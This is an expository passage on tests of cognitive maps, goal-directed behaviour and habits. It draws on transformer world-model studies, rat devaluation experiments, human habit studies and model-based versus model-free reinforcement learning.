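Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, ran something close to a maze experiment on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They turned taxi trips in Manhattan into sequences listing the origin, the destination and the compass direction of each turn, and trained networks from scratch to predict the next turn. The training data did not include the street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes calculated with some noise in the distances, and a third on random walks.

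The networks produced valid routes between new pairs of intersections 96% to 99% of the time, and the first network found the shortest route in 97% of cases. A linear probe recovered the taxi's current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time. The networks therefore appeared to have learned the map, judging by the usual tests.

Vafa and colleagues distrusted these tests because an agent can often name a legal next move while knowing very little. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, played until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

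Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. Two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination can be continued in the same ways. On a score for this, where the true map gets 1, the network trained on shortest routes got 0.10 and the network trained on random walks got 0.50. They also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. A map drawn from real routes, with errors added at the same rate as the network's, was far more accurate.

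To test detours, the experimenters randomly replaced some of each network's chosen turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. When they did this on 1% of steps, the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% valid routes to 66%, and on 10% of steps it fell to 6%. The network trained on random walks still produced about half valid routes when they replaced 75% of its turns. The difference recalls Tolman's strip-maps, since the network trained only on efficient routes often failed once it was forced off them. The detours put the taxi somewhere unexpected but left the street map unchanged, so they are more like a new start in the plus maze than a blocked alley.

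Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) overturned this conclusion for the random-walk network in *World Modeling in Transformers*, where they found an accurate map in its activations. They could reliably identify 99.6% of the intersections. For held-out intersections, a probe correctly identified the next intersection along a given street 89% of the time. The network also used the map. When they edited its activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection next to the goal, it chose the right move from the new position in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

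The random-walk network had a separate signal for the compass direction of the goal. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this signal, more than 99% of moves stayed legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached the goal fell from 94% to 23%. A researcher who decoded only the map would have missed this signal, which steers the taxi and is the part Guthrie objected that a map leaves out.

The network failed detours at least partly because it lost track of which intersection it was at. It stores intersections as overlapping patterns. When a trip is already long and the goal is still far away, which is very rare in its training data, the signal for the current intersection weakens and other intersections interfere with it. The network then makes a turn that is legal at another intersection but not at the current one. Strengthening the correct signal raised its success on detours from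 63% to 72%.

The networks trained on shortest routes did have poor maps. In the first of these networks, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of the intersections, using a simpler readout than the 2024 probe, and the network completed none of their detours. Yet it also had a signal for the direction of the goal, and when they changed that signal, the network followed it. It therefore had something like a destination but a poor map of the streets, although someone who saw only its failure on the detours might have concluded that it was not heading anywhere in particular.

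Success would not have shown planning either. A network can choose each turn as it comes, without working out a full route in advance, if it represents which streets leave the current intersection and which direction the goal is in (the fourth row of the table).

### What carries over to a new task

A detour test keeps the task the same, but the latent-learning experiments required rats to use what they had learned for a new purpose. Two research groups have tried to test whether neural networks can do this too.

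Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, retrain a network briefly on small invented tasks and look at how it generalises. In the simplest case, they label every state of the world 0 or 1 at random, show the network a few labelled examples, and ask it about others. A network that has learned those states should give the same answer for any two inputs that lead to the same state, and should often give different answers for inputs that lead to different ones. The two scores are

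R = P(same answer | same state)

D = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A network that always answers 1 gets a perfect R and a D of zero, so both scores are necessary.

The paper's main example is a transformer trained to predict the orbits of planets, which it did well even for solar systems it had not seen. When the transformer was then trained to output the force on each planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the sample of data. In the board game Othello, networks tended to generalise based on which moves were legal next rather than on the full board position. On a large grid, the equivalent would be treating all the interior squares as one, since each allows the same four moves.

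The taxi network is a reason for some caution about treating that as strong evidence against a map. Beckmann and colleagues found that it also produces similar patterns for intersections with the same legal turns, yet it can still tell nearly all of them apart. The similarity even helps, because a network that mistakes one such intersection for another will usually still make a legal turn. A network may therefore generalise by legal moves on a new task and still have a usable map for the old one, though a map tied to one task would not be a cognitive map.

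Lampinen and colleagues modelled their tests directly on the rat experiments. In one, an agent moves through mazes that each contain 20 objects, seeing only the 5-by-5 block of squares around it. During training it has to find 15 of the objects, and it passes the other five many times without being sent to them. It then has to find those five. Agents did much worse on them than on the trained objects, and some of their successes probably came from wandering until they reached the right object.

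Two tests without mazes gave cleaner results. In the first, networks learned thousands of codes, each replacing 40 symbols with others. They saw the full definition of every code in training, but for some codes they never saw certain symbols used in a message. The networks could recite these definitions, and could encode the missing symbols when the definition was in the prompt. Without it, they scored close to zero. In the second test, networks had to reverse facts they had learned, such as answering "Who taught Aristotle?" after learning "Plato taught Aristotle". They failed at this too, although they did it easily when the original sentence was in the prompt.

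So the network had stored the information and could use information of this kind, but it did not use what it had stored. Lampinen and colleagues then put relevant episodes from training back into the prompt, in most tests alongside irrelevant ones. With these episodes, the networks nearly solved the codes and the reversals and did better in the mazes, though agents there still scored well below their results on trained objects. The researchers chose the episodes themselves, so the tests leave out the hard part of remembering, which is selecting the episodes to retrieve. The networks also needed practice at using information within a single prompt. Without that practice, they scored only about 12% on reversals and 6% on codes, even with the retrieved episodes.

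A probe might well find the location of an untrained object in one of the maze agents, yet the agent might be unable to go there when asked. That failure would not be evidence that the agent lacks goals, since it pursues the trained ones competently. When Lampinen and colleagues left strong associations in a set of invented facts, ordinary networks did fairly well on reversals without retrieval, much as a rat can find food by going to the lamp beside it.

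### Mazes in words

Ida Momennejad and colleagues began the language-model version of these experiments with CogEval, a set of tests presented in a 2023 paper subtitled "No emergent planning". They described small networks of connected rooms in words and asked eight language models, including GPT-4, to find rewards in them. They then moved rewards, changed connections, and asked for shortcuts and detours, following designs from experiments on people. The models solved some of the simpler problems, but on others they invented connections between rooms or went round in loops.

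That result is about models from 2023, all since replaced by newer ones, and it doesn't establish a limit on language models in general. It was also ambiguous at the time, because a model that invents a door is wrong about the map but could still be searching carefully for the reward.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, tried to teach language models the search they were missing. They trained models on written descriptions of grids up to 10 by 10, each with exactly one valid path, and tested them on grids up to 20 by 20. Models trained to give only the moves, or to write out the path backwards before answering, did well on grids within the training sizes but mostly failed on larger ones. Other models learned to write out a whole search, listing the possible moves from each square and where each move led until they reached the goal,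 then tracing the path back. These models still succeeded more than 40% of the time on problems well beyond the hardest in training.

Kim and colleagues call the written search a "cognitive map", but it is closer to planning in the sense used here, because the model compares where different moves lead before it makes one. Prompting alone did not produce this search. The models that failed had the same goal square in their instructions as those that succeeded, so a missing goal cannot explain the difference.

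## Tests that change the value of the outcome

Blocking a path or moving the start tests whether an agent can find a new route to a place, but not whether it goes there because of what it will get. To test that, psychologists change what the reward is worth and leave the maze or lever as it was.

### Outcome devaluation

Adams and Dickinson introduced the standard procedure, outcome devaluation, in 1981. Bouton (2021) describes its design in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then removes the lever, feeds the rat some pellets and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, so it learns to reject the pellets. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever, but pressing it produces nothing.

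The rat should now press less if it had been pressing to get pellets, but carry on if it had been pressing out of habit. Any rat presses less once food stops coming, so the experimenter needs a control group. Control rats get the same pellets and injections, but on separate days, so they don't learn to dislike the pellets.

The final test must give no pellets, because a sickening pellet after each press would punish the press directly, and punishment weakens habits too. Without pellets, the rat can adjust only by combining two things it learned at different times, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018) point to a mouse experiment that broke this rule in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze*. During the six days in which the mice learned to dislike the food, they also ran the maze and kept finding that food at the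 end of it. Punishment could therefore explain why some of them later stopped making their usual turn.

Another version uses two actions. Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, describe a rat that presses a lever for pellets and pulls a chain for sugar solution. The rat eats its fill of one of the two and can then use both the lever and the chain, but neither produces a reward. It tends to avoid the action that used to produce the food it ate, whereas a general loss of appetite would have reduced both actions.

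The test can distinguish controllers B and C of the nine-square grid. Suppose an agent can open a left drawer, which holds a copper token, or a right drawer, which holds a silver one. Handing in either token earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, controller B learns a value of 1 for handing in each token and 0.9 for opening each drawer. The experimenter then removes the drawers, gives the agent copper tokens and gives no reward for handing them in. B's value for handing in copper falls to 0, but its value for opening the left drawer stays at 0.9, because B updates the value of a move only after making it. When the drawers return, B still values both equally, so it does not favor the right one. Controller C looks ahead, computes 0.9 × 0 = 0 for the left drawer, and opens the right.

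An agent with a successor representation also passes this test. It stores how often each drawer leads to copper, stores the value of copper separately, and multiplies the two when it chooses. Passing therefore shows that the agent's choice depends on the value of the outcome, but not that the agent searched through possible actions.

### Contingency degradation

A goal-directed action also depends on the link between the action and its outcome, and contingency degradation tests this dependence. The rat learns to press for pellets as before, and the experimenter then delivers the same pellets whether or not the rat presses. The pellets keep their value, but pressing no longer affects whether the rat gets them. Mannella and colleagues report that animals then press less.

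Researchers measure the strength of the link as

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If a press brings a pellet 60% of the time and waiting brings none, ΔP is 0.6, but it drops to 0 if waiting also brings a pellet 60% of the time.

Degradation is less decisive than devaluation in one respect. Food keeps coming, so controller B can also adjust by learning from experience that waiting brings as much food as pressing. The two tests can also give different results for the same animal. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which rats with damage to hippocampal structures ignored a degraded link but still responded to devaluation.

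### What long training does

*Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes a 1982 experiment in which Adams compared rats with different amounts of training. Rats with moderate training pressed a lever less once the food it delivered was devalued, but rats trained far beyond the point where they had learned the task kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. This is the classic evidence that repetition turns a goal-directed action into a habit.

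In a later study, *Motivational Control after Extended Instrumental Training* (1995), Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then tested some of them when they were no longer hungry. These rats pressed less only if they had eaten the pellets while full between training and test, presumably because that taught them that the pellets were worth less then. After longer training, this experience made no difference. In a second experiment, the researchers traced the change to how much the rats had eaten the pellets while hungry, rather than how much they had practised pressing. Long training may therefore make the rat's valuation of the food harder to change, as well as, or instead of, making the box trigger the press.

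The amount of practice doesn't by itself determine whether rats form a habit. Bouton's group rewarded rats for pressing only during a 30-second tone, and the rats were still sensitive to devaluation after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses. Rats that can press throughout a session may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. In Bouton's experiments, habit formation depended on whether the food was predictable. Rats that earned a pellet in every tone formed a habit, while rats that earned the same number of pellets, but in only half of the tones, didn't. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is certain. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats ignored devaluation after two or eight sessions and became sensitive to it after 16, the reverse of the classic order.

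Habits can also be undone. Bouton reviews experiments in which an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings made rats goal-directed again, and concludes that habit learning suppresses the earlier knowledge without erasing it. If so, an overtrained rat still knows that pressing the lever produces a pellet, but a researcher who decoded that knowledge from its brain would be wrong to infer that the rat was using it.

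Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, built a simulated agent that works this way. It has a fast controller that stores values and a slow one that searches. For each action, the fast controller stores a range of likely values instead of a single number. The agent searches before taking action a in state s only if

VPI(s, a) > R · τ

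The value of perfect information (VPI) is the expected gain from knowing an action's exact value. R is the average reward per unit of time and τ is how long the search takes, so Rτ is the reward the agent gives up while it searches. Early in training, the ranges for the actions' values are wide and overlap, so more exact values could change the choice and searching is worthwhile. After long training, the ranges are narrow and the best action is clear, so the agent acts on its stored values and doesn't respond to the devaluation. If two actions are equally good, their ranges keep overlapping, and the agent stays sensitive to devaluation however long it trains. Rats trained with a choice between two actions also tend to remain goal-directed.

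After long training, Keramati and colleagues' agent fails the devaluation test even though its model of the world is intact. So failing the test doesn't show that an agent has no map, or that it never plans with one.

### Places, turns and the worth of the food

The plus maze separates rats that head for a place from rats that repeat a turn. The standard test never varies what the food is worth, so it doesn't show whether the first group is pursuing a goal or the second is acting from habit. Kosaki and colleagues combined the test with devaluation of the food.

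The experiment trained 32 hungry rats and used the 24 that learned the task and were trained correctly. Each rat always started in the same arm and found chocolate-flavoured sugar pellets in the same side arm, so it could learn the place, the turn or both. After about 38 trials on average, each rat had two test days. On each day it could eat freely for an hour, then ran once from the opposite arm with no food in the maze. The free food was the chocolate pellets on one day and the rat's ordinary diet on the other, and half the rats had the pellets first. Both meals could fill the rat up, but only the pellets would make it tire of the reward.

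After eating ordinary food, 14 rats went to the old place and 10 repeated the turn, a nearly even split. After eating pellets, 6 went to the place and 18 repeated the turn. Kosaki and colleagues concluded that the same rats had learned both strategies. When the pellets became less appealing, the rats relied less on the place strategy and mostly repeated the turn.

The rats may instead have been deliberately avoiding the place with the unwanted food. The maze had only two side arms, so avoiding that place and repeating their turn would have taken them to the same arm. Kosaki and colleagues think avoidance is unlikely because it would require the rats to rely on place, and they had shown no clear preference for the place when the pellets were still attractive. Rats with no reason to run should also have been slower, but they took 11.7 seconds on average against 9.8, a difference that could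 easily be chance.

The second experiment gives a better reason to doubt the avoidance explanation. Rats need the hippocampus for the place strategy. Kosaki and colleagues destroyed it in 12 rats and performed sham surgery on 10 others. They also lit the room unevenly and filled it with landmarks to encourage the intact rats to use the place strategy.

| Rats | After ordinary food | After chocolate pellets |
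|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, intact | 14 place, 10 turn | 6 place, 18 turn, no clear change in speed |
| Experiment 2, intact | Mostly place | Mostly place, but slower |
| Experiment 2, without a hippocampus | Mostly turn | Mostly turn, no slower |

The intact rats in the second experiment knew the place and still went there when they were tired of the pellets, but they took longer to arrive. The rats without a hippocampus repeated the turn at about the same speed whatever they had eaten. Earlier studies had found that such rats still take the value of food into account when they press levers, so they could probably still tell that the pellets were worth less.

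Together the experiments are fairly good evidence that repeating a turn is a habit, but weaker evidence that the place strategy is goal-directed. In the second experiment, devaluation changed how fast the intact rats ran but not which arm they chose. The difference between intact and damaged rats in this change of speed narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Measuring only the choice of arm would have suggested that both groups were insensitive to value.

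An animal doesn't need a map to pursue a goal. Kosaki and colleagues describe a study by Sage and Knowlton in which rats collected food from arms of a maze marked by lights. Devaluing the food slowed the rats down early in training, but not after long training. Running to a light doesn't require a map, but early in training the rats did it to get the food. Conversely, a controller with the row "at the junction, go west" would keep heading for the right place after the food became worthless. Map use and goal pursuit may often occur together in rats, but an experimenter has to test for each separately.

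### Inducing habits in people

If long training turns actions into habits, it should do so in people too. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried five times to find this effect and failed each time (*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, 2018). Only one earlier experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues (2009), had found it.

In the first experiment, students pressed a foot pedal to avoid a mild shock to the left or right wrist. Some had two training trials per signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students. On average, responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other, and longer training made no reliable difference. A version with unpleasant noises and up to 96 trials per signal also gave no evidence that more practice made people less flexible. The last experiment repeated Tricomi's design,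 in which people press keys for two snacks and then eat their fill of one. One group had made about 2,100 presses on average and the other about 11,400. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they had eaten, and to the same extent.

These failures make earlier results harder to interpret. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often keep responding for worthless outcomes, which researchers had taken as a sign of strong habits. But weak control by goals could also explain this behavior, and the devaluation test doesn't distinguish the two. In one study that de Wit and colleagues cite, the patients' errors were associated with poor knowledge of which response earned which outcome. This suggests weak control by goals.

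Molinero and colleagues instead used contingency degradation, which weakens or reverses the link between an action and its outcome, in three preregistered experiments. Pressing a key earned coins 60% of the time and waiting earned none. Participants practised with one symbol on the screen for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for six. At test, pressing still earned coins 60% of the time, but waiting earned them 90% of the time, so ΔP, the chance of coins after pressing minus the chance after waiting, went from 0.6 to −0.3. Molinero and colleagues made the link negative because pressing cost nothing, so a person who wanted coins would have been right to keep pressing if the link had only weakened. In the largest experiment, with 147 people, the rate fell from about 0.9 presses a second to 0.4 for both symbols, and four times as much practice had no detectable effect.

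Some people did keep pressing, but they tended to be the ones who still believed that pressing brought coins. They were acting on a mistaken model of the task, which can't be distinguished from habit by counting presses alone. *Kicking the habit (2018)* raises a similar doubt about an earlier devaluation task, in which people knew enough about the outcomes that they could have chosen their seemingly habitual responses on purpose.

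People do form habits, however. A later study, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, used a phone game and found that longer training made participants less sensitive to devaluation. Time pressure can also reveal habits. Molinero and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people practised one set of responses at length and then had to learn another. They slipped back into the old responses when they had 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but overrode the habit when they had longer.

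### Devaluing an outcome for a machine

Keramati and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning agent with devaluation, and it behaved like Adams's rats, but they had designed it as a model of the rat. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a devaluation experiment for the harder case of an agent whose controller nobody designed, though they have not run it. They want to know whether a machine could help explain compulsive behaviour, but the design would work equally well for testing whether an agent pursues an outcome.

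The experimenter trains identical copies of an agent by the consequences of their actions, one copy briefly and another at length. In much of reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the network, and the agent may never observe it. In the example of the drawers and tokens, the agent does observe the tokens, and the experimenter can devalue them separately from the action. It would be wise to train one drawer at a time, since having a choice during training seems to prevent rats from forming habits.

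The experimenter then devalues copper, either silently or by announcement. In the silent version, the agent hands in copper tokens in a separate phase and earns nothing, without comment from anyone. In the announced version, the experimenter tells the agent that copper is now worthless. The drawers then come back, and the agent chooses without feedback. The experimenter also checks whether the agent knows which drawer holds which token.

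If long training has produced a habit, only the copy with long training should keep opening the left drawer, and it should still correctly report on the knowledge check that the drawer holds copper. If the agent has only weakly learned what each drawer leads to, both copies should keep opening the left drawer and do badly on the check. This comparison addresses the ambiguity that concerned de Wit and colleagues.

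Silent devaluation is harder to interpret in a neural network than in controller B's table. Training on worthless copper changes the same network that chooses the drawer, so it could make the agent less likely to open the left drawer, or any drawer, for reasons unrelated to copper. The experimenter can control for this by swapping the tokens between the drawers for half of the copies. If each copy then avoids whichever drawer held copper, a general change in the network is a poor explanation.

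Language models pose a problem that rats don't, because their training text includes accounts of people and animals that respond flexibly after a little practice and rigidly after a lot. A model could produce exactly this pattern by continuing the kind of story it appears to be in. Schulz and Scheuber's main control is a "told copy", the same model before the experiment's training, which is given a written account of that training and then tested. If the told copy shows the same pattern, the experiment can't distinguish an effect of training from an effect of reading a description. If it doesn't, training had an effect that the description alone did not, provided that the experimenter has first shown that the copy can use such a description on another task.

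Schulz and Scheuber also suggest asking models from other developers to predict the result in advance. They tried this on a published study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower after a relaxation text. Three models predicted the direction and size of both changes, though they said they didn't know the study. The scores were therefore predictable from text about people, whether or not GPT-4 was in any state resembling anxiety. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that examined machines in psychiatric terms or for comparable states. None of the studies on text-trained machines had used either control.

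Behaviour in such a simple task can have many causes, so they put most weight on silencing the network's pathway from cue to response and checking whether the agent becomes sensitive to value again. This works only if the researcher can tell that habit pathway apart from the rest of the network.

### Telling an agent that its goal has changed

Many tests of language-model agents change the goal by rewriting the prompt. This is much easier than devaluing a trained outcome, but it gives weaker evidence of planning. A goal in the prompt is part of the situation that triggers the response, so rewriting it changes the cue without changing the value of any outcome. A habit can follow the new goal, just as the 72-row version of controller A follows its goal square.

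Announcing that copper is worthless is a better test, because the announcement mentions the token and not the drawer. To act on it, an agent that learned about the drawers in training has to recall which one holds copper. De Wit and colleagues devalued outcomes for people in the same way, for instance by announcing a stock market crash that made some coins worthless. If the prompt also lists the contents of the drawers, the test no longer requires recall, since the agent can read the answer. Even a good announcement states the new value in words, and the agent has been trained to act on words. The test can therefore show that the agent uses a value it has just been told, but not that a value it acquired in training was guiding it before the announcement.

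Silent devaluation tests for the acquired value, and the experimenter must know what the agent learned to value and when. Odd preferences in a finished model are therefore hard to classify as habits or goals from behaviour alone. One example is GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to a useless key in Arghal and colleagues' grid.

Running both versions on the same agent would be more informative than running either alone. An agent might avoid the left drawer after an announcement but keep opening it after handing in copper for nothing. It would then know what the drawer holds and could use that knowledge when prompted by a sentence, but its ordinary choices would depend on stored values. Keramati and colleagues' model predicts a different failure after long training. An announcement updates the slow controller's information but not the stored values, which determine whether the agent searches at all.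 An overtrained agent could therefore learn that copper is worthless and still open the left drawer.

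## Fitting models of learning to choices

In a devaluation test, researchers change an outcome once and then check whether behaviour changes. They can also vary the rewards a little on every trial and collect hundreds of choices from each subject. They then write formulas for how a habit learner and a planner would respond to the same sequence of outcomes, and see which formula predicts the choices better. This comparison can only show which of the formulas they included predicts best.

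### Three ways to compute a value

Let r(s) be the reward in state s, and V(s) the total reward to expect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. A model-free learner that moves from s to s′ computes a prediction error,

δ = r(s) + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

and corrects the stored value by a fraction α of it, called the learning rate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · δ

Subramanian and colleagues trace this method back to a checkers program of 1959.

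A model-based learner looks one step ahead, using the probability T(s, s′) that s′ follows s:

V(s) = r(s) + γ · Σ T(s, s′) · V(s′)

The sum runs over every state s′ that could come next. To get V(s′), the learner applies the same equation to s′, and continues until the paths end. Where it has a choice of actions, it uses the best one.

The successor representation comes from writing out that calculation in full, as *Reward Bases* does. If r and V now list the rewards and values of all states, and T is the whole table of transition probabilities under the agent's current behaviour, then

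V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = M r

Tr is the reward expected one step ahead, T²r is the reward expected two steps ahead, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves r unchanged. The expression in brackets, M, is the stored table of expected visits that solved the latent-learning problem on the nine squares. An agent can learn M with the model-free rule by predicting visits instead of rewards. For this reason, *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues that choices that look model-based may need little more than model-free mechanisms.

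### Two changes that separate the three

Suppose state 1 leads to state 3 and then to state 5, while state 2 leads to state 4 and then to state 6. State 5 gives a reward of 10, state 6 gives a reward of 1, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). After enough experience, all three learners assign state 1 a value of 10 and state 2 a value of 1, so they choose to start at state 1.

The experimenter raises the reward at state 6 to 20, then starts the learners only at states 3 and 4 so that they encounter the new reward. The model-free learner corrects its values for states 6 and 4, but its stored value for state 2 stays at 1 because it never revisits that state. The successor learner's row for state 2 still lists one visit each to states 2, 4 and 6, and multiplying that row by the new rewards gives 20. The model-based learner simulates the steps ahead from state 2 and also gets 20.

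In the other version, the rewards stay at 10 and 1, but state 3 now leads to 6 and state 4 leads to 5. The learners again learn this by starting at 3 and 4. The successor learner updates its rows for those two states, but its row for state 1 still predicts a visit to 5.

| Learner | Values of 1 and 2 after training | After the reward at 6 rises to 20 | After the paths cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10 and 1, chooses 1 | 10 and 1, chooses 1 | 10 and 1, chooses 1 |
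| Successor representation | 10 and 1, chooses 1 | 10 and 20, chooses 2 | 10 and 1, chooses 1 |
| Model-based | 10 and 1, chooses 1 | 10 and 20, chooses 2 | 1 and 10, chooses 2 |

Only the second change separates the successor learner from the planner. Because the paths are so short, a successor learner could pass even that test by looking one step ahead. From state 1 it would reach state 3, whose row is up to date, and would choose correctly.

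Ida Momennejad and colleagues, who later built the CogEval tests for language models, tested both changes on people in a 2017 study. In the first experiment, 58 people watched sequences of pictures that ended in rewards, then rated which starting picture led to more reward. Their ratings shifted in the right direction after both changes, but shifted more when the rewards changed than when the paths changed. People also took longer to answer after the paths changed, as one would expect if they sometimes had to search because their stored predictions were out of date.

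In the second experiment, people chose a route through the rooms of a castle. The odds that they switched to the better first move were about twice as high after a change of rewards as after a change of paths. To test whether people simply find it harder to learn about new doors than about new prizes, the experimenters added a condition in which the doors stayed the same, but a large prize appeared in a final room that people had learned to skip. A planner handles this like any other change of reward, but a successor learner doesn't, because its table counts visits under its old behaviour, in which it never entered that room. People switched less often in this condition than after the simple change of rewards, and about as often as after the change of paths.

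No learner in the table behaves like this alone. A pure planner would do equally well on both changes, and a pure successor learner would fail completely when the paths changed, but people did not. A mixture of planning and model-free learning doesn't fit either, because neither part does better on one change than the other. A weighted mixture of planning and the successor representation did fit. A successor learner could produce the same pattern if it partly updated its successor representation between trials by replaying remembered or imagined paths.

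### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the task that most later studies of people have used. On each of 201 trials, a person first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to one second-stage state, say pink, on 70% of trials and to the other, blue, on 30%. Option B does the reverse. In pink or blue, the person chooses again between two options, each of which pays money with its own probability. These probabilities drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so there is always something to learn. The 70% and 30% chances of reaching each state never change.

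The informative trials are the ones with a rare transition. Suppose a person values pink and blue equally, at 0.5, chooses A, lands unexpectedly in blue, and wins. With a learning rate of 0.2, a model-free learner that credits the win directly to A raises A from 0.5 to 0.6 and leaves B at 0.5, so it prefers A next time. A model-based learner raises the value of blue to 0.6 and looks ahead:

value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

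value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

It prefers B, the option more likely to lead back to blue. The two learners therefore differ in when they tend to repeat the first choice.

| Previous trial | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Stay | Stay |
| Rare transition, reward | Stay | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Stay |

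The 17 people in the experiment did some of each. Reward made them more likely to stay, as the model-free rule predicts, but its effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as the model-based rule predicts. Daw and colleagues then fitted a hybrid in which both learners run side by side and a weight w mixes their values:

Q(a) = w · Q_MB(a) + (1 − w) · Q_MF(a)

Here Q_MB and Q_MF are the model-based and model-free values of option a. Fitting means finding the w, learning rates and other settings that make a person's actual sequence of choices most probable. The median w was 0.39. With that weight, A leads B in the example above by 0.045 after the rare win and by 0.077 after a win that followed a common transition. The person would probably stay in both cases, but would be less likely to do so after the rare win.

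The model-free part of the hybrid is somewhat more capable than controller B. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes a version whose update includes an eligibility trace, a brief memory of recent choices that lets the final reward adjust the learned value of the first choice on the same trial. Fitting the model also means estimating the strength of this adjustment.

Daw and colleagues also scanned people's brains during the task. Prediction errors in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers associate with model-free learning, reflected both model-free and model-based values, although the team had expected them not to depend on the transition structure. The signal tended to be more model-based in people whose choices looked more model-based. One explanation the team offers is that a planner trains the habit system, which then produces the planned actions without further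 planning. If so, a choice can look model-based even if the person did no search when making it.

### Habits that pass for plans

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, built learners that produce the model-based pattern without looking ahead. One of them, the "reward-as-cue" agent, treats the outcome of the last trial as part of its current situation. There are four such situations, since the last trial ended in pink or blue and either paid or didn't. By model-free learning, the agent arrives at a fixed rule for each:

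- After a reward in pink, choose A.
- After a reward in blue, choose B.
- After no reward in pink, choose B.
- After no reward in blue, choose A.

An agent that chose A, landed in blue and won will now choose B, as the planner would. The rule reproduces the whole model-based column of the table, but it is a stimulus-response habit in the strict sense, like controller A with four rows. It contains no record of where A and B lead, and its values don't change as the rewards drift.

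A second agent, "latent-state", keeps a running estimate of which second-stage state is the good one and responds to each estimate in a fixed way. It resembles the planner even more closely, because its estimate draws on many past trials, while the reward-as-cue agent responds only to the last trial.

How much this matters depends on the version of the task. Akam and colleagues mainly studied a simplified version meant for animals, which has more reliable transitions, no second choice, and one state that is clearly more rewarding for a block of trials at a time. The cue rule works well on that version, and an overtrained animal has plenty of chances to learn it. On the original task, the last reward is a poor guide to the best next choice, and the rule produces only a weak model-based pattern. But the latent-state agent's choices look much like a planner's on both versions.

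Fitting distinguishes these agents better than the stay-or-switch table does. When Akam and colleagues fitted each of their agents to data simulated from every agent, the one that had generated the data always fitted best. But this works only if researchers include the right agent among the candidates. If they fit only the planner and the simple model-free learner, they will misclassify the latent-state agent as a planner.

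The simulations also showed that the original task gives people little reason to plan. The planner won on 55.7% of trials and the simple model-free learner on 55.8%, so a person who doesn't plan may be able to but see no benefit. On the simplified task, the planner did better, winning on 64.9% of trials compared with 59.4% for the model-free learner.

Experimenters can make the fixed rules fail by occasionally swapping the transitions, so that A starts to lead mostly to blue. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses this design. After a swap, the rule "reward in pink, so choose A" usually leads to blue instead, so no fixed rule linking the place of the last reward to the next choice works for long. A planner only has to revise its transition probabilities to adapt.

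### Plans that pass for habits

Planning can also be mistaken for model-free learning. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) gave participants more detailed instructions, and the participants' choices became mainly model-based, with little or no simple model-free influence. The researchers presented the instructions as a story, according to their account of the work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* They suspected that earlier participants had also been planning, but with a mistaken model of the task.

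Akam and colleagues showed how this could happen by simulating a planner that revises its estimates of the transition probabilities after every trial, even though the true probabilities are fixed. If the revisions are large, then after the planner chooses A, lands in blue and wins, it assigns a high probability to A leading to blue. It chooses A again to get back to blue, and the standard analysis counts this as model-free. The weight w would be low for this agent, even though it makes every choice by looking ahead.

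The instructions might have changed how people chose rather than revealed how they had chosen before. Either way, a median w of 0.39 doesn't measure how much people plan, because w is the weighting of two particular formulas that best fits a person's choices, assuming the person understood the task as the experimenter did.

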